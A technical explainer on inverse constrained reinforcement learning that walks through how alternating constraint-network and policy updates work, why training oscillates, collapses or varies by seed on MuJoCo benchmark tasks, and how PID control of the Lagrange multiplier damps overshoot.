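# Training instability when learning constraints from demonstrations with alternating constraint-network and policy updates

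## How a constraint is learned by alternating updates

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers, from recordings of an expert, which behaviour the expert treats as off limits. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state of an environment. The training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward from the environment. In ICRL, the designers already have the reward but not the constraints, which are often hard to write down. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of human drivers, whose implicit speed limit and following distance change with traffic, weather and social norms.

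Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, earns reward for the distance it covers in either direction. Running backwards is easier for it than running forwards, so a policy that follows the reward alone runs backwards. In the expert's recordings, however, the robot never goes below −3 on the x-axis. The expert presumably has a reason for giving up reward, and the most likely reason is that the region below −3 is off limits.

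Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this intuition into a statistical criterion for small environments with a countable number of states. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), usually cited as Malik et al., extended it to continuous robot control in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the list of forbidden states with a constraint network, a neural network that scores each state and action as allowed or forbidden, and alternated between training that network and training the policy. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still uses this scheme. Its outer part fits a classifier to separate the learner's states from the expert's, and its inner part trains a policy on the known reward under that classifier.

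### Reward under a budget

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. One run through it, from first state to last, is a trajectory, written τ. J(π, r) stands for the total reward that a policy π collects on average over its trajectories. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget α, and the policy's problem becomes

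$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \le \alpha .$$

The constraint is soft when the budget is above zero, because the policy may enter states that carry a cost as long as the average cost stays within the budget. If the budget is zero, the constraint is hard and the policy may never visit a state-action pair with any cost.

The usual way to solve this is to fold the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a non-negative weight on the cost:

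$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_{\pi} \; J(\pi, r) - \lambda \, \big( J(\pi, c) - \alpha \big).$$

For a fixed λ this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. After some policy training, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier by a step of size η in proportion to the overspend, and never lets it go below zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta \, ( J(\pi, c) - \alpha ) \big).$$

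Suppose η is 0.1 and the budget is 0.05. A policy with an average cost of 0.45 raises λ by 0.04 per update. If the policy's cost then drops to zero, λ falls by only 0.005 per update, and it cannot fall faster because cost is never negative. A smaller budget makes this asymmetry larger, and with a budget of zero the update can never lower λ.

That matters for the 2021 method, which aims at hard constraints. Its network outputs values strictly between 0 and 1, so every step has a small cost and no policy can meet a zero budget. Anwar and colleagues therefore describe solving the soft version with a "very small" budget, but their list of settings gives it as 0.0.

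The updates combine a method from *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far one update can move a policy. The 2018 convergence proof requires the estimate of the policy's value to change fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so that the slower quantities can be treated as fixed while the faster ones settle. The proof also takes the cost function as given, whereas in ICRL the cost function changes during training.

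### How likely the demonstrations are

To choose among constraints, Scobee and Sastry ask how probable each one makes the expert's recordings. They borrow a model of a noisily rational agent from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for inferring rewards. Under a constraint set C, the agent produces trajectory τ with probability

$$p(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)} \, \mathbb{1}^{C}(\tau)}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta r(\tau')} \, \mathbb{1}^{C}(\tau').$$

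Here r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, and the indicator is 1 if the trajectory breaks no constraint in C and 0 otherwise. β sets how closely the agent follows the reward. The agent behaves randomly when β is zero and approaches perfect optimization as β grows without limit. The likelihood of the dataset is the product of these terms over the demonstrations.

The reward and the demonstrations are fixed, so a constraint can raise the likelihood only by shrinking Z(C), and it must do so without ruling out any demonstration. It should therefore remove trajectories that a reward-seeking agent would probably take but the expert never took. For example, suppose three routes lead to a goal with rewards 3, 2 and 0, β is 1, and the expert always takes the route with reward 2. Without a constraint, the model gives that route a probability of 26%. Forbidding the highest-reward route raises this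 to 88%, while forbidding only the lowest-reward route raises it to 27%.

Nobody can list all the state-action pairs in a continuous space, so Anwar and colleagues replace the indicator with a constraint network ζ, whose output for a single step is close to 1 for "allowed" and close to 0 for "forbidden". The score of a trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps, and the cost is 1 − ζ. Over a long episode, this product can be low even when every step scores close to 1. For example, a trajectory of 1,000 steps that each score 0.999 scores only about 0.37.

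With N demonstrations, and θ for the network's parameters, the average log-likelihood is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ \beta r(\tau_i) + \log \zeta_\theta(\tau_i) \big] - \log \int e^{\beta r(\tau)} \zeta_\theta(\tau) \, d\tau .$$

The reward term does not depend on θ and drops out on differentiation. The derivative of the last term is an average of ∇ log ζ over all trajectories, each weighted by its reward and its current score. Those weights are exactly the probabilities with which the noisily rational agent would act under the current network. Write π<sub>θ</sub> for that agent's policy, g for the gradient of one trajectory's log-score, and angle brackets for an average over the trajectories of whoever stands in the subscript. Then

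$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \big\langle g(\tau) \big\rangle_{\text{expert}} - \big\langle g(\tau) \big\rangle_{\pi_\theta}, \qquad g(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau).$$

The first term raises the log-feasibility of the expert's steps, and the second lowers the log-feasibility of the policy's steps. The terms have opposite effects on steps that both take. When the policy behaves just like the expert, the terms cancel and the constraint network stops changing.

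The method relies on two approximations. First, the probability model is exact only when actions have deterministic results, as Scobee and Sastry acknowledge. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) later extended the likelihood to random dynamics. Second, the gradient requires samples from a policy with a specific amount of randomness, which an entropy bonus of weight 1/β in the policy's objective would supply. Anwar and colleagues report a weight of zero in all their experiments, so their policy samples are closer to those of a pure reward maximizer than to the distribution in the formula.

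### One round

The policy needs retraining whenever the network changes because the second term of the gradient is an average over what an agent would do under the *current* constraint, which each network update alters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this on a grid. With no constraint, the policy goes straight to the goal through cells that the expert avoids, and the algorithm marks those cells infeasible. The retrained policy takes the next-shortest path, which also crosses cells that the expert avoids, and the algorithm marks those too. This repeats until the policy's path matches the expert's. If the policy were frozen, the network would keep lowering the score of the first shortcut, and the second would never appear in the data.

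In the method of Anwar and colleagues, each round starts with the policy phase, with the constraint network held fixed. PPO trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, and the multiplier λ is updated alongside the policy. On Half-Cheetah, λ starts at 1.0 and has a step size of 0.1. In the first round, the network has random parameters and its scores carry no information about the expert, so one would expect the reward to dominate and the robot to run backwards.

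The finished policy then acts in what the paper calls the nominal environment, a simulator without the constraint, so nothing stops the robot at −3. The algorithm records these trajectories and compares them with the expert's. The expert data consists of 10 trajectories of 1,000 steps each for Half-Cheetah and 45 trajectories of 500 steps each for the four-legged Ant robot.

In the network phase that follows, the policy stays fixed while the algorithm updates the network up to ten times using the gradient formula above. It uses importance weights and an early-stopping rule to limit the harm from samples that no longer fit the changed network. Scores fall in the region beyond −3, where the policy went and the expert did not, but they may also fall elsewhere. The robot's state has 18 dimensions, and an expert who runs forwards differs from a policy that runs backwards in velocity and gait as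 much as in position. A network that penalizes backward motion can therefore separate the two sets of recordings about as well as one that has found the boundary.

In the next round, the algorithm trains the policy with the new cost. If the policy exceeds its cost budget, the multiplier increases, and eventually the penalty for running backwards outweighs the reward. The algorithm repeats the two phases for a set number of rounds.

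### Three nested problems

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, derive the same structure as a game, without the maximum-entropy model. They start from a policy that should fall as little short of the expert's reward as possible, on condition that no candidate constraint charges it more than it charges the expert. Attaching a multiplier to that condition and reordering the terms gives

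$$\max_{c} \; \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \min_{\pi} \; J(\pi_E, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi, r - \lambda c),$$

where π<sub>E</sub> is the expert's policy. The expression reads from the inside out. The policy moves first and most often: for a given constraint and multiplier it maximizes r − λc. The multiplier moves next, up or down according to the policy's cost. Only when these two have produced a constrained policy does the constraint move, towards whatever charges the policy most relative to the expert. Then the inner two start again. Kim and colleagues set the budget to the expert's own cost under the current constraint, so it moves with the constraint, whereas the 2021 method keeps it fixed near zero.

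Some papers describe this procedure as having two levels and others three, depending on whether they treat constrained policy training as a single step. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes two, an inner loop that any standard constrained algorithm can solve and an outer loop that trains a classifier. It also states the assumption that, in every outer iteration, at least one policy can satisfy the current constraint. If the network forbids so much that no policy can, the violation never disappears and the multiplier grows without bound.

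The derivation by Kim and colleagues also assumes that the candidate constraints form a convex set, but the functions a neural network can represent generally do not. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the three-level problem inherently complex because its variables depend on one another. The blog post *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* suggests that the three-level problem may be harder than the original problem of inferring a reward, and describes a reduction that doesn't use the multiplier.

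### A known reward and a small constraint

All of this assumes that the reward function is known. An expert's detour is evidence of a constraint only if the direct route would have earned more reward, which can't be checked without the reward function. Many pairs of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations equally well, and fixing the reward leaves only the constraint ambiguous.

A learned prohibition carries over to new rewards, but a learned penalty added to the reward may not, depending on the sizes of the penalty and the rewards. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example. A short path through some state earns 10, a longer path around it earns 9, and the expert always takes the longer one. A penalty of 1.5 on the state explains this, since the short path is then worth 8.5. If the longer path earns only 8 in a new task, the penalized agent goes through the state, while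 an agent with a learned prohibition still goes around it.

Even with the reward fixed, maximising likelihood alone favours constraints that forbid far too much. In the toy case above, forbidding both of the other routes raises the probability of the expert's route from 88% to 100%, although the route with the lowest reward may be safe and merely unattractive. More generally, Scobee and Sastry show that if any set of state-action pairs may serve as the constraint, forbidding every pair absent from the demonstrations always gives the highest likelihood. Kim and colleagues attribute a related effect to the policy's randomness. A policy with an entropy bonus occasionally visits every reachable state, so forbidding every state the expert did not visit improves the constraint's objective.

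Researchers look for the smallest constraint that still explains the expert's behavior. Scobee and Sastry add one state, action or feature at a time, always choosing the one that rules out the remaining trajectories with the highest total probability. They stop when another addition would barely improve the model's fit to the data. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, this method missed one true constraint, a ban on a diagonal move that an agent would hardly ever have chosen anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, it matched the data very closely but got many of the constraints wrong.

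A neural network offers no such list to stop adding to, so Anwar and colleagues put a sparsity penalty into its objective:

$$R(\theta) = -\delta \sum_{\tau} \big| 1 - \zeta_\theta(\tau) \big| .$$

The sum covers both the expert's and the policy's trajectories, and δ is 0.5 for Half-Cheetah and 0.6 for Ant. The penalty pushes every score towards "allowed", so a score stays low only where this raises the likelihood enough to outweigh the penalty.

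It is uncertain how well this works. One result from Anwar and colleagues supports the method as a whole. They trained two other robots, a simple moving point and an Ant with two disabled legs, under the constraint learned on Ant, and both reached the expert's level. Constraints from two simpler baselines also kept these robots out of the forbidden region, but the robots earned less reward than an agent with no constraint, which Anwar and colleagues attribute to constraints that cover too much. The results in Liu and colleagues' benchmark are less encouraging. On 7-by-7 grids, where one can see the learned constraint, most methods produced policies close to the expert's, but the recovered constraint was usually larger than the true one, and Liu and colleagues judge that the size penalty had limited effect.

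### The tasks and the two measures

Liu and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier researchers had each tested on environments they made themselves. Its core is five control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, each with a boundary on the robot's x-coordinate.

| Task | Allowed region | What earns reward | Maximum steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | x ≥ −3 | distance covered per step, less a charge for large actions | 1,000 |
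| Blocked Ant | x ≥ −3 | distance from the origin, plus a bonus for staying balanced | 500 |
| Biased Pendulum | x ≥ −0.015 | balancing a pole on a cart: 0.1 per step at x ≥ 0, rising to 1 at x ≤ −0.01 | 100 |
| Blocked Walker | x ≥ −3 | distance covered per step, less a charge for large actions | 500 |
| Blocked Swimmer | x ≤ 0.5 | distance covered per step, less a charge for large actions | 500 |

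In each task, the reward encourages the robot to move towards the forbidden region. Liu and colleagues chose the thresholds by experiment so that a policy without access to the constraint would tend to violate it, while one with access would satisfy it, usually with some loss of reward. The pendulum task is the most sensitive of the five because a policy can earn full reward without violating the constraint only in a strip 0.005 units wide. The "expert" in every task is a policy trained with access to the true constraint. The dataset normally includes only the expert's trajectories that don't violate the constraint, and these are not guaranteed to earn the highest possible reward.

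The benchmark scores a method by how its final policy behaves. The violation rate is the share of episodes that breach the true constraint at least once. The feasible reward is what the policy collects in an episode before the first breach, though some captions in the same paper describe it as the reward from trajectories without any violation, which is slightly different. Evaluators need the true constraint to compute both metrics, but the training algorithm doesn't have access to it.

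Anwar and colleagues measured breaches per time step instead, which can give a much lower figure. A policy that breaks the constraint exactly once in every 1,000-step episode has a violation rate of 100% but a per-step rate of 0.1%.

Neither the violation rate nor the feasible reward means much without the other, because a robot that barely moves violates no constraints but also earns little reward. On Blocked Walker, Liu and colleagues report a violation rate of 0% and a feasible reward of about 28 for GACL, a baseline that adds the logarithm of the network's output directly to the reward. For MECL, their version of the 2021 maximum-entropy method, they report a violation rate of 19% and a feasible reward of about 127.

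## What unstable training looks like

When the alternating updates work, the violation rate falls over the rounds, the feasible reward rises towards the expert's, and both curves flatten. Training can go wrong in three ways. In oscillation, the curves never flatten because the policy keeps returning to behaviour that an earlier penalty had eliminated. In constraint collapse, the constraint network outputs nearly the same value for every input, so it forbids almost everything or almost nothing. In seed sensitivity, one run ends well and another badly even though only the random seed differs.

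The clearest demonstrations of oscillation come from very small problems, while researchers have seen over-wide constraints and large differences between random seeds on both small problems and the robot tasks.

### A shortcut with a learned penalty

The following example is an illustration and not a result from any paper. An agent can reach its goal by a shortcut that pays 1 more than the permitted route, and the expert never takes it. The learned constraint is a single number, the penalty w on the shortcut, and p is the share of episodes in which the policy uses it. After each policy phase, the penalty changes by

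$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(p - 0.2).$$

The term p measures how much the policy's behaviour differs from the expert's, as the difference between the two averages does in the likelihood gradient. The 0.2 represents the sparsity penalty, which lowers w whenever the policy takes the shortcut in fewer than 20% of its episodes.

Suppose the policy phase always finds the best response to the current penalty. Then p is 1 while w is below 1, and 0 otherwise. Starting from zero, w rises by 0.08 per round and reaches 1.04 after 13 rounds. The policy then abandons the shortcut, and w falls by 0.02 per round for three rounds, to 0.98. In round 17 the policy returns to the shortcut, and w jumps to 1.06. From then on the same five-round cycle repeats, with one round that uses the shortcut and four that don't.

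On a plot, w would look almost settled because it only moves between 0.98 and 1.06, but the violation rate would jump between 0% and 100%. If training stops after round 21, the final policy never violates the constraint. One more round changes the penalty by only 0.02 but produces a policy that violates the constraint in every episode.

There is a balance point at w = 1 and p = 0.2, but a policy that always picks the best route can't stay there. A noisier policy can reach a balance, as in the maximum-entropy model with β = 1. There, the policy takes the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>w−1</sup>), which declines gradually as the penalty grows. The penalty climbs to about 2.4 and stays there, with the policy still using the shortcut in 20% of episodes. With these numbers, w can't settle once β exceeds 125, where the policy is nearly a perfect optimizer. The 2021 experiments used no entropy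 bonus, which puts them closer to the cycling case, although PPO also limits how quickly a policy can switch routes.

Averaging over seeds would hide the cycle. Ten runs at random points in it have an expected violation rate of 20% in every round, which looks like a steady, mediocre policy that none of the runs produced. Anwar and colleagues average their published robot curves over ten seeds and shade the standard error, which would be only about 13 percentage points in this example. They also smooth the curves in their transfer experiment. A flat averaged curve is therefore weak evidence that the individual runs were stable.

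### Oscillation in experiments

The most direct record of unstable training is in an appendix to Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues' *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022). Their method also alternates between policy training and constraint updates. Each constraint update maximizes the cost of the learner's policies while keeping the expert's cost within a budget. They normally enforce that budget with a fixed penalty weight, but for comparison they built a version with a Lagrange multiplier. This multiplier weights the expert's cost in the constraint update and is separate from the λ that restrains the policy.

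On a 7-by-7 grid, this multiplier oscillated during training. The share of expert demonstrations that satisfied the current constraint started high and then fell, which didn't happen with the fixed penalty. The constraint learned with the multiplier, averaged over five seeds, was still "noisy yet reasonable", so the average again looks better than the training behind it. The evidence is narrow because the multiplier curve comes from one seed on one grid.

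Gaurav and colleagues normally train the constraint against a mixture of all the policies so far. In a second case from the same appendix, they used only the newest policy, and training on the same grid became prone to divergence and cycles. On a cart-pole task, where the learner has to balance a pole while moving right, every version converged quickly. A stable run on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm will be stable on a harder one.

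Oscillation can occur even when the constraint is fixed. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with two actions, L and R. L has the higher value, but an estimated probability attached to each action must stay below a threshold, and the estimates depend on the current policy. While the learner follows L, the estimate for L is above the threshold and the one for R is below it, so the learner switches to R. Once it follows R, the estimate for L drops below the threshold, and the learner switches back. A learner with no memory of earlier rounds repeats this cycle forever.

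In ICRL, either the constraint-network updates or the policy training could cause the violation rate to swing up and down. To find out which, one could freeze the constraint network and keep training the policy. If the swings persist, the problem lies in constrained policy training, and smaller updates to the constraint network won't fix it.

### How a network comes to forbid everything

The formulas of the 2021 method suggest one route to collapse, because they multiply the step scores of a trajectory together. Suppose the network gives every step of a 1,000-step Half-Cheetah episode a score of 0.99, which sounds like a confident "allowed". The trajectory then scores

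$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

and its cost is 0.99996. An episode that spends half its steps in a region with a score of 0.01 has a cost of practically 1. The two episodes differ by 0.00004, so the policy gains almost nothing by respecting the boundary. Neither comes anywhere near a budget of zero, and the multiplier rises by almost its full step of 0.1 at every update.

The sparsity penalty should prevent this, but it suffers from the same problem. The likelihood gradient uses the logarithm of the product, which is a sum over steps and stays informative. The sparsity penalty uses the product itself, and its gradient is

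$$\nabla_\theta R = \delta \sum_\tau \zeta_\theta(\tau)\, g(\tau).$$

Each trajectory's contribution is multiplied by its own score, so at a score of 0.00004 the pull towards "allowed" is almost zero, even though a score this low needs the most correction.

The arithmetic holds even if nobody has observed this, but the product form can cause real collapse on the policy's side only in implementations that compute it. The pseudocode that Liu and colleagues give for the benchmark's policy training instead assigns a cost to each step. These costs add up to 10 for the first Half-Cheetah episode and 500 for the second, so the cost term clearly favors the first.

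A completely uniform constraint would also look different on different tasks. Half-Cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so every policy would have the same total cost and the constraint couldn't change which policy is best. The robot would run backwards as if no constraint existed, the violation rate would be high, and the multiplier would keep climbing. Blocked Walker episodes end when the robot loses its balance. With a score of 0.99 at every step, the cost under the product form is about 0.4 for falling after 50 steps and more than 0.99 for walking all 500. The lowest-cost behaviour is therefore an early fall, which would give a low violation rate and a very low reward.

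The network can also end up forbidding almost nothing. In the shortcut example, this happens if the sparsity pull is above 1 instead of 0.2, because the penalty then falls every round, even while the policy takes the shortcut in every episode. The violation rate stays where it would be without any constraint.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) report related numerical problems in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, where they learn a constraint from recordings alone, without alternating updates in a simulator. When they trained on a loss that linked all the time steps of a trajectory, it became infinite or undefined on Blocked Ant and Half-Cheetah, and the reward collapsed on their other tasks. They attribute this to the chain of multipliers connecting each step to the next, and switched to a loss that treats each step separately.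 They also added a term that discourages the network from marking every expert step as far inside the allowed region, to guard against a constraint that forbids nothing. Their results support the general concern about quantities that accumulate over long trajectories, but they are not evidence that the product form caused a failure in ICRL.

### Constraints that are too wide behind policies that look right

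In a milder failure, which is better documented than full collapse, the constraint network forbids the correct region and also a large harmless area. The policy may still behave like the expert.

The grid worlds in Liu and colleagues' benchmark are the clearest case, where most methods matched the expert's policy but usually learned constraints that were too large. Those methods were BC2L, which trains a plain binary classifier; MECL; and the benchmark's own VICRL, which learns a distribution over constraints.

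Unstable policy training is an unlikely cause here because Liu and colleagues replaced PPO with policy iteration, which computes a policy for a small grid directly and avoids PPO's sampling noise. The product form is also an unlikely cause because a route across such a grid takes about a dozen steps, and twelve steps that each score 0.99 still give a product of 0.89.

A simpler explanation is that the demonstrations contain no evidence about cells the expert had no reason to visit. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, had this problem with a method that has no constraint network. Their algorithm, like Scobee and Sastry's, adds forbidden states one at a time. They tested it on a 6-by-6 grid with 20 trajectories from two experts, one who preferred grass and one who preferred rocks, neither of whom could enter water.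 The algorithm found the water tiles, but it also labeled ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited as forbidden. They attribute these errors to limited coverage in the data. More stable training wouldn't remove such errors.

Anwar and colleagues' transfer experiment shows how an over-wide constraint can go unnoticed on a robot task. On the original Ant task, their own method and GACL both reached the expert's level, while BC2L did much worse. They then transferred each constraint to the partly disabled Ant and the moving point, with five seeds each. The point earns reward for moving counter-clockwise in a circle of radius 10 around the origin. Because the point's body has little in common with Ant's, they trained the constraint for this test on only the x and y coordinates.

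Under the constraints from GACL and BC2L, both robots avoided violations but earned less than an unconstrained agent. The unconstrained agent should be easy to beat, because the evaluation ends an episode as soon as the agent enters the forbidden region, so it loses most of its potential reward. GACL's curves on Ant had not shown this problem. Anwar and colleagues attribute it to constraints that forbid too much, but they measured only reward and violations, not the size of the forbidden set. The new robots may instead have reached positions that were missing from the training data, where the network's output was more or less arbitrary. In either case, matching the expert on the original task did not establish that the constraint was right.

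A learned constraint can legitimately be wider than the true one, though. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* argues, with a proof and experiments, that learning from safe demonstrations recovers the states from which failure has become unavoidable, rather than only the failures themselves. A robot running backwards at full speed at x = −2.9 hasn't crossed the boundary at −3, but it may be unable to stop in time, and a careful expert never gets into that position. The learned constraint should cover such states even though the true constraint doesn't.

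The size of that margin depends on how quickly a robot can stop, so a constraint may not transfer well to a robot with different dynamics. This could explain some of the trouble in the transfer experiment, but not all of it, because the constraint from the maximum-entropy method did transfer to both robots.

A violation rate near zero alongside a reward well below the expert's suggests that the constraint is too wide. The expert's recordings offer a sharper test, because a hard constraint that rules out states the expert visited is too wide regardless of where the true boundary lies. Gaurav and colleagues could apply this test to recordings of real highway traffic, for which the true constraint is unknown. Compared with their own method, the 2021 method and a baseline similar to GACL assigned a high cost to more of the states that human drivers had been in. Both also penalized very large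 gaps between cars, which are hardly dangerous.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

Seed sensitivity is visible only when researchers report the spread between runs or plot the runs separately. Gaurav and colleagues reported the spread, over five seeds, of the mean squared error between the learned and the true constraint. For comparison, a network that outputs 0.5 everywhere has an error of 0.25 if the true constraint takes only the values 0 and 1.

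| Task | Error of the 2021 method | Error of Gaurav and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 0.21 ± 0.16 | 0.02 ± 0.00 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.35 ± 0.17 | 0.05 ± 0.00 |
| Ant | 0.41 ± 0.00 | 0.07 ± 0.00 |

On the cart-pole task and Half-Cheetah, the quality of the constraint that the 2021 method learned depended heavily on the random seed. On Ant, all five seeds gave almost the same large error, and Gaurav and colleagues say the method failed completely. A method can fail the same way on every seed, so a small spread across seeds doesn't by itself show that training worked.

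These figures come from the developers of a competing method, who kept most of the original settings and acknowledge that the 2021 method may need separate tuning for each constraint. The Half-Cheetah results also show again that the accuracy of the policy and the accuracy of the constraint are only loosely related. The 2021 method had a much larger error in its constraint, but its policy was somewhat closer to the expert's than the competing method's was. The distances for both methods varied widely between seeds.

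Large differences between seeds also appear in newer methods that train on fixed datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, ICSDICE, on a constrained Ant task with ten seeds. It violated the true constraint on 87.5 ± 117.0 time steps per 1,000-step episode. A count can't go below zero, so a spread larger than the mean suggests that a few very bad runs account for much of the average. Their own method had 2.8 ± 0.9 violations on this task but 17.6 ± 21.2 on a hopping robot, where the spread was again larger than the mean.

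The cause of these spreads can't be determined from the spreads alone. In the shortcut example, oscillation alone could produce differences between seeds, because each seed would shift the cycle slightly and the runs would stop at different points in it. In another case, each run might settle on a different constraint. The final scores could be identical in both cases, but averaging over recent rounds would help only with the oscillation. Plotting the last rounds of each run separately would distinguish the two cases. The problem may not appear in the final scores at all. If five runs of the shortcut example stop at random points in the cycle, there is about a one-in-three chance that all five have a violation rate of 0%.

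## The view that the Lagrange multiplier is the weak point

Some of this instability may come from the policy phase, as Liu and colleagues suggest in an appendix on the limits of their benchmark. Most of the benchmark's methods restrain the policy with a Lagrange multiplier, and such training is sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and step size. The policy can therefore fail to match the expert's behaviour even when the constraint is correct. Liu and colleagues name this sensitivity as a cause of large variation in training and of convergence to poor solutions, though they don't test it by varying either setting. Constrained policy optimization, an alternative, tries to satisfy the constraint at every policy update, but they expect it to be too slow for a method that retrains its policy in every round.

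The multiplier λ probably causes more trouble in ICRL than in ordinary constrained training. When the constraint is fixed, a bad starting value disrupts training only once. In ICRL, the cost function changes every round, and the right value of λ changes with it. If the code keeps λ from the previous round, policy training starts with a weight that suited the old constraint. If it resets λ, training starts from an arbitrary value again.

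The constraint network is then trained on the behavior of the policy that this λ produced. If λ is too low, the policy keeps violating a constraint that may already be correct, and the next network update lowers the scores of everything the policy did and the expert didn't, including harmless steps. If λ is too high, the network is trained by comparing the expert with a robot that hardly moves.

Gaurav and colleagues' grid experiment supports this view only indirectly, because the multiplier that oscillated was part of the constraint update, not policy training.

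### Why a multiplier overshoots

A game with two numbers shows the mechanism:

$$\min_x \max_y \; xy .$$

In a simple example without the reward, x is the amount by which the policy exceeds its budget and y is the multiplier. The solution is x = y = 0. Each variable follows its own gradient with a step size of 0.1, so at each step x falls by 0.1y and y rises by 0.1x.

If both move at the same time, then

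$$x_{k+1}^2 + y_{k+1}^2 = 1.01\,\big(x_k^2 + y_k^2\big),$$

and after 100 steps the distance from the solution has grown by a factor of 1.01<sup>50</sup>, or about 1.64. Smaller steps slow this spiral but can't reverse it. If the players alternate, so that y responds to the new x, the quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy stays exactly constant. A run that starts at x = 1 and y = 0 then circles the solution about once every 63 steps, at a distance between 0.98 and 1.03, and never settles.

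This happens because y keeps growing while x is positive, so it peaks at about the moment x reaches zero and the policy first meets its budget. The penalty is then strongest when there is no violation left to correct, and it pushes the policy far below the budget. y starts to fall only once the policy is below the budget, and by the time it is small again, the policy is heading back over.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same pattern in robot training, where the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They point out that the standard update is integral control, meaning that the multiplier is a running sum of past violations and so barely responds to what the policy is doing now.

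The xy game is a worst case, though. Stooke and colleagues build on an analysis by Platt and Barr from 1988, which treats the two updates as an oscillator. For a problem that minimizes f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, the damping is

$$A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g ,$$

which is the curvature of the objective plus the weighted curvature of the constraint. In the xy game f is zero and g is a straight line, so nothing damps the motion. If A is positive definite, the oscillations die out, although they may do so slowly. That leaves room for plain multipliers to work well in practice, and *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of reinforcement learning with known constraints, ranks Lagrangian methods highest on safety overall.

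Tuning the step size is only a partial fix. Stooke and colleagues varied it over several orders of magnitude on a task where a four-legged robot walks to a goal past hazards. Larger steps made the cost oscillations shorter and smaller until they vanished, but also lowered the reward. On a related task, a large step made the multiplier swing between its extremes, which seems to have kept the policy from learning the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which a multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations and one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly cautious.

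Some tasks may have no good step size. In one multi-agent control task in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025), a step size of 0.1 led to an unsafe policy, while 0.2 and 0.3 led to unstable training. The paper traces the instability of a related baseline to a budget of zero, which the 2021 ICRL method's settings also use.

The scale of the reward matters too. According to Stooke and colleagues, multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on training as dividing the multiplier's step size by 10. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, VICRL's feasible reward is about 7 on Biased Pendulum and about 13,700 on Blocked Ant, so a step size that suits one task is unlikely to suit the other unless the training code rescales the rewards.

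### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is to add two more terms to the multiplier. The result is a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), a standard device in engineering. After each policy update k, the algorithm measures the overspend Δ, its running sum I and the latest rise in cost D:

$$\Delta_k = J(\pi_k, c) - \alpha, \qquad I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + \Delta_k), \qquad D_k = \max\big(0,\; J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_{k-1}, c)\big),$$

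$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D D_k\big).$$

The constants K<sub>P</sub>, K<sub>I</sub> and K<sub>D</sub> each set the strength of one term. When K<sub>P</sub> and K<sub>D</sub> are zero, this is the ordinary multiplier with step size K<sub>I</sub>.

The integral term is still necessary because only it can hold a steady penalty once the policy is exactly at its budget. The proportional term depends on how far the cost currently exceeds the budget, so it vanishes at that point. In the earlier example, where the policy's cost drops from 0.45 to zero and an ordinary multiplier falls by only 0.005, a proportional term with K<sub>P</sub> = 1 lowers the multiplier by a further 0.45, stopping at zero. In the xy game, the same proportional term turns the endless circle into an inward spiral, and after 100 alternating steps less than 1% of the original distance remains.

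The derivative term raises the penalty whenever the cost is rising, even if the policy is within its budget, so it can act before a violation. It ignores falling costs, so it never works against an improvement. It can't replace the proportional term, because under Stooke and colleagues' equations, a derivative term without the cut-off at zero would only slow the circling in the xy game.

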